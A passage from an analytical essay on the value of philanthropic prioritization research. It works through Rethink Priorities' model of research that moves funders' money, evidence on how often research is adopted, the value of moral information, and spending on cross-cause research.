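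Open Philanthropy saw signs of such optimism in its own figures. It collected 33 rough estimates that its staff had made before recommending grants worth $73 million in US policy and scientific research. All 33 were 100x or more, but only eight, for grants worth $32 million, reached 1,000x. More than half of that $32 million went to one project, Target Malaria. Open Philanthropy thought even these figures were probably too high, because the staff had mostly estimated grants they already wanted to make and had often ignored simple reasons to expect less. Part of this bias comes from wishful thinking, which could inflate an estimate even if there were only one grant to assess, so it adds to the optimizer's curse.

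The remedy is to adjust estimates sceptically towards a prior, as GiveWell does. Open Philanthropy looked at five published collections of cost-effectiveness estimates, in which one standard deviation was a difference of roughly five to ten times. If errors account for half of the variance on a logarithmic scale, an intervention that seems ten times as good as a typical one is probably only about three times as good (√10 ≈ 3.2). If a typical intervention scores 100x, an estimate of 1,000x would shrink to about 320x, far below the bar.

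Staged investigation lets a team check its adjustments. If medium investigations usually lower the estimates from the shallow stage, the team should have marked those estimates down further, and it can use the average fall to correct the next batch. The estimates for rejected causes tend to be too low, since some of these causes scored badly through bad luck. A correct adjustment therefore raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

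Weitzman's advice to start with long shots holds despite the optimizer's curse, unless the funder derives the long shot's 10% chance of success from an inflated estimate. She should apply the sceptical adjustment before she calculates z, and many apparent long shots will then have a low reservation value. The curse is no reason to avoid investigating any that still have a high one, but it is a reason not to fund them after only a shallow investigation.

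### Ideas from outside

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) and Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, also screen long lists in stages. CEARCH is a small team that looks for promising causes, mainly through desk research. Charity Entrepreneurship looks for ideas that new charities could carry out and helps founders start those charities. A new charity needs far less than the $5–30 million a year that Karnofsky had in mind for a cause, so an idea too small for Coefficient Giving may be well worth Charity Entrepreneurship's time.

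In 2022 Open Philanthropy also asked the public for ideas. Its *Cause Exploration Prizes* (2022) offered $25,000 for the best proposal, $15,000 for each of three runners-up and $500 for each of twenty honourable mentions. Chris Smith announced in *Cause Exploration Prizes* that more than 150 people had sent serious entries, and each serious entrant who won no prize could claim $200. The top prize went to a proposal on organophosphate pesticides and other chemicals that harm the brain, and the runners-up wrote about violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism.

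The awards came to a little over $100,000, or about $700 per entry. That is much less than three weeks of a researcher's time would cost, though Open Philanthropy had not checked every claim in the winning entries. Smith called the contest a trial and did not promise to repeat it. None of the four winning topics was among those that Open Philanthropy named for its new public health programme the following year. The contest may still have helped Open Philanthropy find people to work with, which was one of its aims.

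According to comments under Open Philanthropy's *Cause Exploration Prizes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, nine of the ten entries with the most votes from Forum users won at least an honourable mention, as did seven of the ten favourites on a prediction market. About 16% of all entries did so, so ten picked at random would have included one or two. But both top tens missed two of the four main winners, and no forecaster on the market had bet on sickle cell disease or shareholder activism. The judges relied mainly on blind, independent review. If they had read only the ten entries with the most votes, they would not have seen two of the main winners.

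Some entrants complained that Open Philanthropy didn't explain its choices. Even a short explanation of why it chose the four main winners would have helped people write better proposals next time, and would have taken the judges little effort.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, as summarized by the EA Forum Team, argued more broadly that effective altruists are good at comparing options within established causes but have no reliable way to discover new ones. It said they attack rough ideas too early and should first spend time developing them, which it called "green-teaming". It also said that new priorities come mostly from funders, prestigious outsiders or people already inside the movement. The post proposed jobs dedicated to exploration, small and fast grants, and more tolerance for ideas that fail.

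One reply was that the Forum already does some of this. A post there on eradicating the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, seems to have helped start an organisation to do it, and comments on such posts tend to be more supportive than harsh. The critic answered that a few successes don't show that exploration gets enough money, and that an outsider's post may never reach anyone who controls a budget. This is fair but hard to test, because nobody can count the good ideas that went unread, and so nobody can tell from the successes what share of good ideas gets through.

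Coefficient Giving already does part of what the critic wanted. In *Day in the Life*, Mousa (2026) describes an "Incubation" portfolio that makes grants outside existing programmes and develops some topics into new programmes, including education in poorer countries and the use of AI to improve health and incomes. When she investigates a grant, she sometimes asks an expert for the strongest case against it. The Incubation portfolio resembles Karnofsky's exploratory grants of 2013, but its staff choose which topics to explore, so it doesn't answer the complaint about outsiders.

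Weitzman's rule suggests that whether an idea deserves a closer look depends largely on how good it could be, so a shallow investigation should include the strongest case someone can make for it. It should also include objections that would defeat even the best version of the idea, since these lower the reservation value. Investigators can often leave doubts about whether the idea is likely to work until later, because a small chance of a large success may justify more research. Those doubts matter far more when the funder is about to commit millions of dollars.

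Developing ideas takes time, however, so someone has to choose which ones to develop. Shallow investigations of all 150 prize entries, at three weeks each, would take one researcher almost nine years.

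## Rethink Priorities' estimate of research that moves a funder's money

Funders can also pay outsiders to investigate for them. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, who devised the example of the bed nets and the adverts, founded the research group Rethink Priorities in 2018. From 2021 to 2023, its global health team completed 23 reports for five organisations, and Open Philanthropy commissioned 78% of them. A donor choosing between such a group and a charity that helps people directly needs to know how much good a report does. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* (2023) sets out a way to calculate this.

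### The links in the chain

A report does good only if several things happen in turn. The researchers must find a funder to work with, conclude that it should change its grants, and persuade it to do so. The gain then depends on how much money moves, how much better the new grants are, and how much sooner the funder changes than it would have done anyway. Rethink Priorities calls this last quantity the years of counterfactual credit. Putting the links together, the cost of averting one DALY through research is

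C / [ f × r × u × M × (1/b − 1/a) × (2d − 1) × T ]

The table explains the symbols and gives the values in the second of Rethink Priorities' examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Chance of finding a funder | 95% |
| r | Chance that the report recommends a change | 90% |
| u | Chance that the funder follows it | 30% |
| M | Money the report could affect each year | $1 million |
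| a | Cost per DALY of the funder's present grants | $1,000 |
| b | Cost per DALY of the recommended grants | $100 |
| d | Chance that the change is an improvement | 99% |
| T | Years of credit | 1 |
| C | Cost of the research | $115,000 |

The cost of the research includes about $70,000 for the report, which takes 2.5 people eight weeks, and about $45,000 for finding the funder, which takes one person three months. Both amounts are based on $181,000 per person per year.

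Multiplying r by u gives 27%, Rethink Priorities' figure for the chance that a report changes the grant. With a 95% chance of finding a funder, the report is expected to move $256,500. That money would have averted 257 DALYs at the old rate and averts 2,565 at the new one, a gain of about 2,308. The factor 2d − 1 assumes each wrong recommendation cancels out a right one, so a 1% chance of error reduces the gain by 2%, to 2,262. Dividing $115,000 by 2,262 gives about $51 per DALY, which Rethink Priorities rounds to $50.

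Rethink Priorities doesn't list the 95% among the inputs for this example, but readers need it to reproduce the figures. It also describes 257 and 2,565 as the DALYs averted before and after the funder changes its mind, which is a little misleading because these are averages that include the cases, about three in four, in which the research would achieve nothing. A funder who did follow the advice would go from averting 1,000 DALYs a year to averting 10,000.

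### Research against bed nets

Rethink Priorities compares the result with GiveWell's estimate for its recommended charities, which Rethink Priorities reports as $50 to $100 per DALY. On these inputs, paying for the report does about as much good per dollar as giving to those charities, or up to twice as much, even though the credit lasts only a year.

In the first example, research moves a funder from spending $20,000 per DALY to spending $250. Rethink Priorities gives a research cost of $88,000 and a result of $89 per DALY. But it lists the same staffing as in the second example, so the research should cost $115,000 here too. The result is then about $115 per DALY, just outside GiveWell's range.

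Several inputs in the second example could easily be wrong, and the table shows how much each would matter.

| Change to the second example | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| None | $51 |
| The funder follows the advice 10% of the time | $152 |
| The funder would have changed six months later anyway | $102 |
| The recommended grants cost $316 per DALY | $211 |
| Switching uses up 20% of the first year's money | $65 |
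| The researchers already work with the funder | $29 |

The research is at least as cost-effective as a charity at $100 per DALY if the funder follows the advice at least 15% of the time. For the research to match a charity at $50 per DALY, the funder would have to follow the advice slightly more than 30% of the time.

The $316 row applies the sceptical adjustment to the report's main claim, reducing a tenfold improvement to about threefold. This alone quadruples the cost per DALY. Rethink Priorities' 99% chance of being right about the direction doesn't account for this, because a recommendation can be right about the direction and still greatly overstate the improvement.

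The report's dollar value depends on who pays for it. A donor who could otherwise avert DALYs for $50 to $100 each should pay at most $113,000 to $226,000 to avert 2,262 of them. The funder should be willing to pay much more. With the report, it can expect its $1 million to avert about 3,380 DALYs instead of 1,000, so it would still avert more DALYs after paying a fee of up to about $700,000. A funder that understood this would buy the research itself, so those that need outside donors to pay may be the least likely to listen to the findings.

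### Weak funders and excellent ones

Rethink Priorities concludes that persuading a weak funder to become a middling one can do as much good as advising an excellent one, even though the weak funder still ends up making worse grants. This is because the research gets credit only for the improvement, which is 1/b − 1/a for each dollar moved.

Moving $1 million from grants that cost $1,000 per DALY averted to grants that cost $200 averts an extra 4,000 DALYs, while moving it from $60 to $50 averts an extra 3,333. The second funder ends up averting four times as many DALYs as the first, but it would have averted most of them without the research. In Rethink Priorities' animal welfare version of this comparison, the research costs $1.64 per DALY when it moves a funder from $20 to $10 per DALY, and $2.46 when it moves one from $6 to $5.

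Beyond a certain point, how bad the old grants were makes little difference to the gain. If the weak funder had started at $20,000 per DALY instead of $1,000, the gain would have been 4,950 DALYs instead of 4,000. The quality of the new grants matters more, and many funders have a limited choice of these. A foundation set up to fight HIV or high blood pressure may be able to fund only programmes for that disease, and a government department may face similar limits by law.

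The comparison also assumes that both funders are equally likely to follow advice. If the excellent funder follows it 60% of the time, the weak one must follow it at least 50% of the time to be the better client. But the weak funder's grants may be weak because it doesn't choose them on evidence. A larger budget lowers the required rate. With $10 million to move, the weak funder would need to follow the advice only 5% of the time.

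Rethink Priorities assumes that the chance of finding something better doesn't depend on how good a funder's current grants are, though it acknowledges that improvements become harder to find as grants get better. Its estimate therefore leaves out one consideration that favours funders whose grants are weaker.

### How often decision-makers follow research

The 30% chance that the funder follows the advice is a guess. Some of the best evidence on it comes from American cities. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. The trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, aimed, for example, at getting more people to pay their bills on time. In 21 trials the city changed a message it already sent,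 and in 52 it sent a new one. By 2021 the cities had adopted the messages they tested in 27% of the trials.

Of the 33 trials that found a statistically significant benefit, the cities adopted ten, or 30%, which matches Rethink Priorities' guess. But they also adopted 25% of the ideas that had no effect or a negative one. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, although with so few trials a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but this increase wasn't statistically significant either.

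A trial is worthless to a city that ignores the result, but a report from Rethink Priorities may be useful even to a funder who doesn't look closely at the evidence, because it may be how the funder first hears of an option. Such a funder can do more good by adopting the idea if it is sound. But the funder won't catch mistakes, so the report's value depends entirely on whether the researchers were right.

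By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the trial changed an existing message or introduced a new one. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages and 12% of new ones. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. Somebody was already responsible for sending the old letter, so changing the wording was easy, whereas nobody was responsible for sending a new one once the trial ended. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful factors.

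In Rethink Priorities' second example, the cost would be about $23 per DALY if the research advice had a 67% chance of being followed, and about $130 if the chance were 12%. Advice on improving a programme that a funder already runs may therefore be a much better use of researchers' time than advice to start a new one, unless the new programme is several times better.

Researchers shouldn't be too confident of predicting who will act on their findings. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 experts to predict the results. The experts were close on the overall adoption rate, but expected cities to adopt 47% of the ideas with significant benefits and 11% of those without. They also expected only a small difference between existing and new communications.

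None of these rates shows what would have happened without the research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured that in Brazil by telling only some mayors about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Telling them made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. If a funder responds as the mayors did, the second example costs about $150 per DALY. The mayors hadn't asked for the information, though, and a funder who commissions a report is probably readier to act on it. The letters were also cheap and simple, which makes 10 points look low for advice that requires a funder to close one programme and open another.

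Adoption rates elsewhere vary widely. In the studies that DellaVigna and colleagues collect, 24% of innovations tested with money from the US aid agency reached more than a million people, and China's government extended 54% of its regional policy experiments to the whole country. These studies define success too differently to show whether 30% is right for a foundation, but they give little support to a rate near 100%.

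### Counting the grants that changed

A research group can also look back and count the money that moved. GiveWell did this after "red teaming" its four top charities, having staff search for faults in its case for funding them. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five researchers spent two weeks on each charity. They guessed that the faults they found would lead to $5–40 million in new grants the following year and prevent another $5–40 million, out of about $325 million. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* puts the actual figures at roughly $37 million in new grants and $20 million in grants prevented.

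Forty weeks of staff time would cost about $140,000 at Rethink Priorities' rates. If GiveWell moved $20 million from grants at $100 per DALY to grants at $90, it averted about 22,000 more DALYs, at a research cost of around $6 each. The 10% improvement is illustrative, and the cost excludes the other researchers who helped and the work of correcting the faults. Even so, the result suggests that an excellent funder can be a very good client when it moves a lot of money and the researchers work in-house.

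Other counts show how much a group's estimated impact depends on what would have happened anyway. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Influenced Giving Reports* estimate that its recommendations influenced at least $59 million in donations between January 2019 and March 2025. It thinks that $28 million of this would not have reached its recommended charities otherwise. Claiming credit for the full $59 million would roughly double the group's apparent value.

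Rethink Priorities has published less of this kind of evidence about itself. In its 2019 survey, 35 people answered a question about whether its research had changed what they did, and they credited it with influencing seven donations and 13 changes to research. In 2023 it said it had influenced tens of millions of dollars and had spent about $14 million since it began. At the second example's rate of about $2.23 moved for each dollar of research, $14 million of research would move about $31 million. The claim is consistent with the model but too vague to be much of a test. Some of the money it influenced might also have gone to the same place without the research, and much of the $14 million paid for other kinds of work.

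Rethink Priorities has said its biggest early mistake was failing to plan how each project would influence anyone and spending too little on measuring its impact. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* still reports mainly activity, including 180 pieces of research and partnerships with 84 clients.

### What the model leaves out

Rethink Priorities acknowledges many limitations in its estimate. It assumes that funders can switch at no cost, though they may have to make final grants to old partners, hire new staff or find an organisation to run the new programme. It ignores the option of investing money to give later. It treats each funder as acting alone, though others may respond by moving their money in or out. It also counts only expected value, so a funder who dislikes risk might judge the same report differently.

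The number of useful reports may be limited too. Researchers are likely to start with the questions where they can change the most, and later reports to the same funder will then be worth less. A report that opens up an unfamiliar area could reverse this decline for a while.

The method suits only research that compares the cost-effectiveness of interventions. Rethink Priorities also studies broader questions, such as how much weight to give the future, which may affect many grants without leading directly to any of them. Anyone who thinks this broader work has no value can add its cost to that of the reports that do move money. If those reports take up half of the staff's time, the second example's cost doubles to $102 per DALY.

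Years of credit may be the hardest input to estimate, because even the funder may not know what it would have done without the research. Rethink Priorities suggests that most reports bring a decision forward by a short time, while a few lead to changes that wouldn't have happened for ten or twenty years. Suppose nine reports in ten bring a change forward by six months and the tenth by ten years. The average is 1.45 years, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the tenth report. A group that looked back at only its last five reports would often find none with such a large effect, and would badly underestimate the value of its research.

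Rethink Priorities also has a conflict of interest, because it relies on donations and its model supports the case for giving them. This can distort the estimate even if nobody is dishonest. If its estimates of five of the multiplied inputs were each 20% too high, the true cost would be about $126 per DALY instead of $51, though none of the five would look unreasonable. Counting money moved also gives researchers a reason to recommend changes, since a report that recommends no change scores zero.

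Rethink Priorities published its spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own figures, which is a partial remedy. A better one would be for the funder to write down its plans before seeing the report, so that someone outside the research group could later compare those plans with the grants. GiveWell also did its own count, but it had at least published a forecast beforehand.

### The later models

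The method became part of the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a tool that Rethink Priorities released in 2023. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number, and the tool draws 150,000 random combinations. It also randomly simulates whether a project fails or the funder ignores it, so users can see how often research achieves nothing. It counts the cost of research as the good the same money would have done if spent on interventions. Rethink Priorities built this part of the model to help choose its own projects.

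The tool doesn't always favour research. A reader who tried Rethink Priorities' default settings found that campaigns for chicken welfare did several times as much good per dollar as any of the animal welfare research projects.

Rethink Priorities found that unlikely combinations of extreme inputs produced much of the expected value, even for fairly ordinary projects. It also warns that the tool draws each input independently, which could matter a great deal for research. Suppose half of funders follow advice 50% of the time but could gain only 1,000 DALYs from it, while the other half follow it 10% of the time and could gain 9,000. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 DALYs per report. The true average is 700, because the funders with the most to gain are the least likely to follow advice.

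In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donors' money among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. A new model sets the split by combining 14 worldviews, which differ, for example, on how much animals and the distant future matter. A companion tool, Donor Compass, suggests a split based on the user's own beliefs. The model and Donor Compass compare funds rather than research projects, so they don't replace the earlier method.

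Rethink Priorities decides where the new fund's pooled money goes, so it no longer has to persuade a funder to follow its advice, which was the weakest step between its research and the money moved. It does have to persuade donors to contribute. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Coefficient Giving and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, among others, and has done paid research for Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. It charges no fee for managing the fund and relies on donations to pay for the research behind it.

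Rethink Priorities says it will spend more on improving the model as the fund grows, which makes sense because the value of information rises with the amount of money it guides. If better research made each dollar do 1% more good, it would be worth about $10,000 to a fund with $1 million to give away, which is less than a month of one researcher's time costs. It would be worth $2 million for the $200 million budget that Rethink Priorities assumes when it calculates the split.

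## What further global priorities research is worth

Some questions, such as how much animals matter, affect many grants at once, and Rethink Priorities' method doesn't cover them. Global priorities research includes both these questions and more practical comparisons between problems. In its profile *Global priorities research*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the first kind foundational and the second applied.

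Nobody has measured the value of further global priorities research. Existing estimates come from working through one donor's moral doubts, from an overall judgement about human extinction, and from a model of how to divide effort between searching for good options and acting on them.

### Paying for moral philosophy

A funder can know exactly what a grant will do for hens and still not know how much that matters. Philosophers have applied the value of information to this kind of doubt by putting moral theories where the earlier formula had states of the world. Write C(T) for the funder's credence in a moral theory T, and CW_T(A) for the choice-worthiness of option A, meaning how strongly T favours it. If I stands for what she might learn, the value of moral information is

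E_I[ max_A Σ_T C(T|I) CW_T(A) ] − max_A Σ_T C(T) CW_T(A)

The information can be an argument, an intuition or an experience, as long as it ought to change her moral beliefs.

In the main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million. Bed nets would provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Campaigns for cage-free eggs would spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage for every $100. She is 99% sure this has no moral value, but sees a 1% chance that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In that case, the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy human years. Their expected value is only 38,000 years, so she funds the nets.

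Learning the truth about hens would be worth 0.01 × (3,800,000 − 100,000) = 37,000 years. She should pay up to $3.7 million for it if that money is additional to her $10 million, or up to $2.7 million if it comes out of the $10 million. Perfect information adds 37% to the expected result here, compared with 9% in the choice between nets and adverts, because her default is now the safe option and she might learn that the alternative is 38 times better.

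Moral philosophy won't give her certainty, but suppose she can find out which side the philosophical arguments favour on balance, and that they favour the right side with probability a. This information is then worth 136,000a − 99,000 years, or nothing if that figure is negative.

| Reliability of philosophical argument | Value in healthy years | Share of a fixed budget worth paying |
|---|---|---|
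| 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 90% | 23,400 | 19% |
| 75% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

The value disappears below about 72.8%. With the adverts, the foundation had to avoid rejecting something that worked, but here most of the danger lies in false alarms, because the leader is 99% sure that there is nothing to find. A method that never overlooked a real moral claim would still be worthless to her if it endorsed more than 37% of the empty ones.

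A second example concerns a student who could become an aid worker and save 100 strangers' lives, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. Given these beliefs, she should choose law. But perfect moral information would be worth 41% of her 40-year career, so she should be willing to spend over 16 years studying ethics to get it. That is the most time she should spend, and a few years might teach her nearly everything. Long study could also close off some career options, and it takes years off the end of a career, when people often achieve most.

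The 16-year figure also depends on the unit used to compare the two views. The example assumes that helping her family is equally valuable on both views, so the impartial view makes strangers matter 100 times more than she thought. If she instead holds the value of helping strangers fixed, the impartial view makes her family matter 100 times less. The stakes are then far lower if the impartial view is true, and the same calculation gives about three and a half months of study. The same philosophers accept that either comparison can be reasonable. A student who hasn't decided between them can't use the 16-year figure to plan her studies.

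### How far moral argument can be trusted

The foundation leader should switch to the hens once her credence that they matter passes 2.6%, so she doesn't have to settle the question. She needs only an argument that is about 2.7 times as likely to turn up if they matter as if they don't.

The leader can't easily find out whether moral philosophy is reliable enough. GiveWell will eventually see whether glasses raised people's spending, but no later result will show whether the hens mattered. One suggestion is to look at past experience, counting the months someone has spent on ethics, how often she changed her mind and how much each change altered her choices. A change of mind may reflect too much confidence in the latest argument, but self-interest and habit also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both are probably true, and neither provides an estimate of reliability,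 which matters because the leader should pay nothing if reliability is 70% but 19% of the budget if it is 90%.

The philosophers also make the larger claim that research on moral questions is among the top moral priorities of our time. They estimate that it gets less than 0.05% of world output, or at most about $60 billion a year. They argue that although the typical moral philosopher may have almost no influence, a few, such as Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer, have had a great deal. These examples are evidence that moral philosophers can change the world, but not that they improve it, and people still disagree about whether Marx's influence did good.

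The calculation supports spending less than $2.7 million, which would require more confidence in the results than anyone has justified. If the research is 75% reliable, its answer about hens is worth about $300,000 to the leader, enough to pay one researcher for about 20 months at Rethink Priorities' rates. Reading the existing literature would take much less time.

### A guess about extinction

80,000 Hours judged it plausible that better prioritization by international organisations, charities and governments could lower the risk of human extinction by 1% to 10%, or raise world economic output by more than 10%. It also guessed that doubling the resources for global priorities research would achieve about 1% of the full benefit. It put current spending on the research at $5–10 million a year.

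On these figures, the research would save lives very cheaply. On the cautious reading, the 1% is a share of the existing risk. If that risk is 10% and the doubling has to last ten years at $10 million a year, the risk falls by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth 80,000 lives in a world of 8 billion people, at $1,250 each. If the 10% means percentage points and the doubling costs $5 million a year, the cost falls to about $6 a life. Bed nets cost $3,000 a life in the earlier example. But the two estimates for research differ by a factor of 200, and if the cautious one overestimates the risk reduction by a factor of two and a half, bed nets are as good.

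80,000 Hours doesn't derive the 1–10% figure from anything. It argues more generally that some problems are far more pressing than others, noting that saving a life costs over $1 million through health spending in rich countries and under $10,000 with bed nets in Africa. It also points out that past generations failed to recognize great wrongs such as slavery, so there may be serious problems nobody has noticed yet.

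It also rests on past cases in which priorities research influenced where money went. GiveWell redirected at least $39.7 million in donations in 2015, and Open Philanthropy advised on grants of $76.7 million. The UK government moved £2.5 billion into research on the diseases that cause the most suffering, after lobbying in which the Global Priorities Project played a small part. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, which ranks policies by costs and benefits, helped persuade the Bush administration to start a $1.2 billion malaria programme.

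Three of these four examples are about health, and much of the work behind them compared ways of improving health rather than whole problems. They are decent evidence that research can move money towards better health programmes. They provide very little evidence about whether research can improve spending on extinction risk, where a funder would have to know which spending reduces the risk.

An older edition of 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* gave no range for extinction and relied more on the value of information. 80,000 Hours argued that nobody had made a large, systematic attempt to compare causes, so even a failed attempt would be useful because it would rule the project out. It also admitted that progress in this research can be hard to recognize. That weakens the argument, because a funder can't rule out a project if she can't tell that it has failed. 80,000 Hours acknowledged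 that it might be biased, since its parent charity did such research.

Its own plans have since changed, and by 2025 it had announced that it was committing fully to AI. *Doing Prioritization Better* therefore counts all five of its full-time prioritization posts as work within one cause, though about three of them had previously been devoted to comparing causes. An organisation that has chosen a cause has less use for research comparing causes, unless it is willing to reverse its decision.

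### Half of all effort on search

The third estimate comes from a model for calculating what share of effort should go to looking for better projects. Let s be that share, and suppose the number of projects found, k, is proportional to s. The rest of the effort, 1 − s, goes to the best project found.

The answer depends on how fast the best find improves as the search grows. Suppose the value of projects follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project is worth more than x is x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail, with more of the total value in a few exceptional projects. Among k projects, about k × x^(−α) will be worth more than x. That number falls to one when x = k^(1/α), so the best of k is typically worth about that much. The total good done is then proportional to

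(1 − s) × s^(1/α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − s)/α = s, so the best share for search is

s = 1/(1 + α)

The last column of the table covers the case where later finds tend to resemble earlier ones, so that k finds offer only as much variety as √k independent ones. The value of the best find then grows as k^(1/(2α)), and the share for search falls to 1/(1 + 2α).

| α | Improvement in the best find from ten times as many finds | Share for search | Share if finds resemble each other |
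|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.2 times | 25% | 14% |

Spending more than half of the budget on search is therefore optimal only if α is below 1. The mean of this distribution is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. So when the formula recommends spending more than half on search, every plan has infinite expected value, and a funder can't rank the plans by expected value. She can still compare their typical results, as the formula does, but that is a different goal from maximizing expected value. Real projects also have limited benefits. A health programme, for example, can't save more people than are ill.

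The researcher who developed this argument in 2022 assigned a 45% probability to the claim that effective altruists should spend more than half of their effort searching for new projects, but only 20% to its being true mostly for the reasons in his model. When he published the work in 2025, he warned that he no longer necessarily endorsed all of it. He also acknowledged that he had exaggerated the importance of search by mostly ignoring the lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail.

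It is an open question whether impact follows a power law, such as a Pareto distribution, or a lognormal distribution. *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found one model that produces power laws and an unfinished work whose author seemed to be leaning away from power laws.

With a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, and each tenfold increase in the number of projects found improves the best one by a smaller factor than the last. The published cost-effectiveness figures that Open Philanthropy collected had a standard deviation of a factor of five to ten. If the true values were that spread out, a funder who found 100 projects should have spent 37–45% of her effort searching, and one who found 10,000 should have spent 28–36%.

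Poor evaluation lowers the share further. If half the variance in those figures is error, as in the earlier sceptical adjustment, the share for 100 finds drops to 22–29%. A funder who chose among her finds at random would gain nothing from having more.

Already knowing some good projects also lowers the share of effort the funder should spend on searching. Suppose she could find 100 projects by spending all her effort on search, and she already knows of 50 equally promising ones from other people's searches. With α at 1, the best share to spend on searching falls from 50% to 25%. If she already knew of 100, she shouldn't search at all. Effective altruists have been searching for well over a decade, so a rule for someone starting from nothing overstates how much they should search now.

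One omission, by contrast, makes the model understate the share for search. The model assumes that the best project can absorb any amount of work without becoming less effective. If the good the project does grows only with the square root of the effort put into it, the share for search is 2/(2 + α), which stays above half for any α below 2. Searching may also have diminishing returns as the easy finds run out, which would bring the share back down.

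The 2022 work goes further when a funder has to evaluate the projects she finds. If she finds ten equally promising and unrelated projects, it recommends spending as much on evaluating each as on carrying out the winner, which leaves 9% for direct work. If the ten are strongly correlated, direct work gets about a third. Both results assume that evaluation reliably identifies the best project, which the researcher himself calls unrealistic. He also noted that when training GPT-3, OpenAI used about 12% of its computing power on smaller models, though perhaps only to check for problems, and he estimated that Google used 10–30% on experiments for its T5 model. Both companies could quickly see which designs worked, which ought to make search more attractive to them than to a charity funder.

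A single share also doesn't specify timing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort between thinking of new approaches and pursuing those she has. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and she can't tell which. Her best strategy is to keep alternating between the two, rather than finish searching before she starts work. A funder who gets no results from a cause after five years faces the same ambiguity.

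### What people spend on it

The available figures on spending appear to agree, with several putting the share at around a tenth. They count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| $5–6 million, for 2015 | Four organisations' work comparing whole problems | Over $500 billion spent worldwide on improving the world |
| Under $10 million, made in 2017 | All research by effective altruists to find or judge opportunities | About $100 million in grants by Open Philanthropy in 2016 |
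| 9–12%, made in 2022 | Research comparing causes | All the movement's resources |
| 8.8%, made in 2025 | Staff who compare causes | Staff who do any kind of prioritization at ten organisations |

The 2017 estimate is an upper limit. It assumed fewer than 100 researchers at $50,000 each and doubled the total to cover support staff, but the organisations it named had only about 28 researchers in total. It also included GiveWell's work on health charities, which the 2022 and 2025 figures for comparing causes should leave out.

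*Doing Prioritization Better* has the most detailed count of prioritization staff. It finds the equivalent of 198 full-time staff comparing interventions within a cause, 19.5 comparing causes, and about four comparing interventions across causes. At Rethink Priorities' cost of $181,000 a person, the last two groups would cost about $4 million a year and all three about $40 million. Whether effective altruists seem to neglect prioritization therefore depends on whether comparisons within a cause are included.

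The larger figure is generous because it includes about 45 Open Philanthropy grantmakers and the equivalent of 32 staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who study threats from AI more than they rank ways to reduce them.

The count comes from Rethink Priorities, which had most of the few people working across causes. It argues that the movement may be "radically misallocating" its effort by doing so little cross-cause research. A nine-to-one split is not enough to establish this. Comparing causes may need few people, since there are few causes, and the right split depends on how much one more researcher of each kind would improve decisions. Rethink Priorities lists that question as one it would like someone to investigate.

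A funder should put her research into choosing a cause if causes differ greatly while the projects within each are much alike. If projects differ more than causes do, she should compare projects, whatever cause they belong to. In fields where nobody can get reliable data on single projects, comparing causes may be the best she can do.

### The institutes that closed

Of the 19.5 staff comparing causes, 15.8 worked at the Global Priorities Institute. It opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to bring philosophers, economists and psychologists to these questions, and closed at the end of July 2025. The institute's account of its history doesn't explain why it closed. If nothing else had changed and none of its staff had continued this work elsewhere, the closure would have left the equivalent of about seven people comparing causes or working across them, at a cost of roughly $1.3 million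 a year.

The institute left a large body of papers, several books, and research agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology that others can take up. It also held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Chicago, MIT and Stanford. It expects a community of interested researchers to continue much of its research. That is plausible for published academic questions, but a scattered community may have less reason to work on what a funder most needs to know.

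The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which worked closely with the institute, has also closed. It ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Forethought Foundation*. Forethought Research is a separate organisation that shares a founder with it, the philosopher William MacAskill.

Coefficient Giving also closed the team that was meant to prioritize among global catastrophic risks. Its last leader explained that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The programme staff for each risk knew their fields better than the team did and had more contacts, so the team mostly helped with their projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. Senior staff concluded that the team wasn't on course to answer their most important questions. A second team, which investigated broad worldview questions, ended later that year because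 its members left for other jobs.

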